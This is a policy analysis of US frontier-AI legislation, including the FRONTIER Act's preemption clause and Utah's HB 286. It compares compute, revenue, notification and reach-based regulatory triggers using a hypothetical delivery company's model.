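The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, its Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would exempt state laws that protect minors, so the feed laws would mostly stay in force.

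On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but they will hold 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there and the president's signature. Trahan will also have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

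### Five designs for one company

Suppose an American delivery company trains a single model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model ranks the feed in the company's shopping app, guides 3,000 pavement robots and answers customers in text. The app has 60 million monthly users, of whom 4 million use the chat. The company's yearly revenue is $4 billion. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, renting the chips for the training run would cost about $140 million.

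The company could instead train three separate models: a ranker (1.5 × 10^26 FLOP), a text model (3 × 10^25) and a robot controller that outputs only movements (2 × 10^25). The total compute would be the same, but the models would no longer learn from each other's data.

| Design | One combined model | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional exclusion, with a threshold of 10^26 | Probably covered | None covered |
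| Rebuttable presumption above 10^26 | Covered | Only the ranker, until the company rebuts the presumption |
| Notification only, above 10^25 | Company reports it | Company reports all three |
| Company-level trigger, revenue above $500 million | Company covered | Company covered |
| Trigger by reach | Feed, robots and chat covered after launch | The same |

**Definitional exclusion** is the approach in California, New York and Illinois, whose laws cover only foundation models, meaning those designed for general output. The combined model writes text and does three quite different jobs, so it is probably a foundation model, though the company could argue that it never designed the model for general output. The exclusion places no burden on developers of narrow models. But the company can avoid the law by splitting the model, because the remaining text model would be under the states' threshold,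 though still above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Regulators would be unlikely to fix this by reading the definition broadly, because American courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* takes this change into account.

A law could create a rebuttable presumption that any model above the threshold is covered unless the developer proves that it is narrow. The company couldn't prove this for the combined model, which talks to customers. For a separate ranker, it could show that the only outputs are probabilities. The regulator would at least learn that the ranker exists, but the ranker would then be free of duties, however much harm the feed did. Preparing the evidence would take the company some time, and reviewing it would take the regulator more. At two person-months for each of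 the 81 models forecast above 10^26, reviews would take more than 13 person-years, even before any rankers were reviewed.

Under a notification-only rule, the company would tell a regulator how much compute it used, what the model takes in and produces, and which products contain it. This might take a few days, since the company already has the information. The notice would be due before launch, whereas China's registry accepts filings after launch. A notice doesn't make anything safer by itself, and a company could describe its model as vaguely as Douyin describes its feed.

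A **company-level trigger** attaches duties to the company, so splitting the model makes no difference. Such duties would suit firm-wide matters, such as security, whistleblowers and incident reports from the feed, the robots and the chat together. A revenue test of $500 million covers this company but would also cover supermarkets that train almost nothing, unless the law added a compute test, as SB 53 does. If the test were $1 billion a year of spending on AI research and this company spent $600 million, it would be outside. Either test would miss a small laboratory with a dangerous narrow model.

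A law could instead apply according to a product's reach or deployment, covering feeds with 45 million users, fleets of 1,000 robots and chatbots with a million users. A company with all three products at that scale would be covered for each of them, whatever models run them. The law would also cover a harmful feed with enough users even if it ran on a very small ranking model. But it wouldn't apply until products reached those thresholds, and it wouldn't cover a thief who copied the chatbot's text model.

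Lawmakers can combine thresholds for compute, revenue and users. A Utah bill, HB 286, used a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations and would have put its heaviest duties on developers with revenue of at least $500 million. Those developers would also have needed child protection plans for chatbots with a million monthly users. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

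For large narrow models, the most promising approach is probably to combine a notification requirement with a reach trigger. Notification lets officials know what exists before launch, and a reach trigger adds duties where many people are exposed. Neither requires deciding whether a model is general. An American agency that received this company's notice could pass the section on robots to workplace and traffic authorities, but it would have no federal regulator to send the section on the feed to. Section 9(b), in the form the House received it, might also prevent a state from requiring the notice itself.
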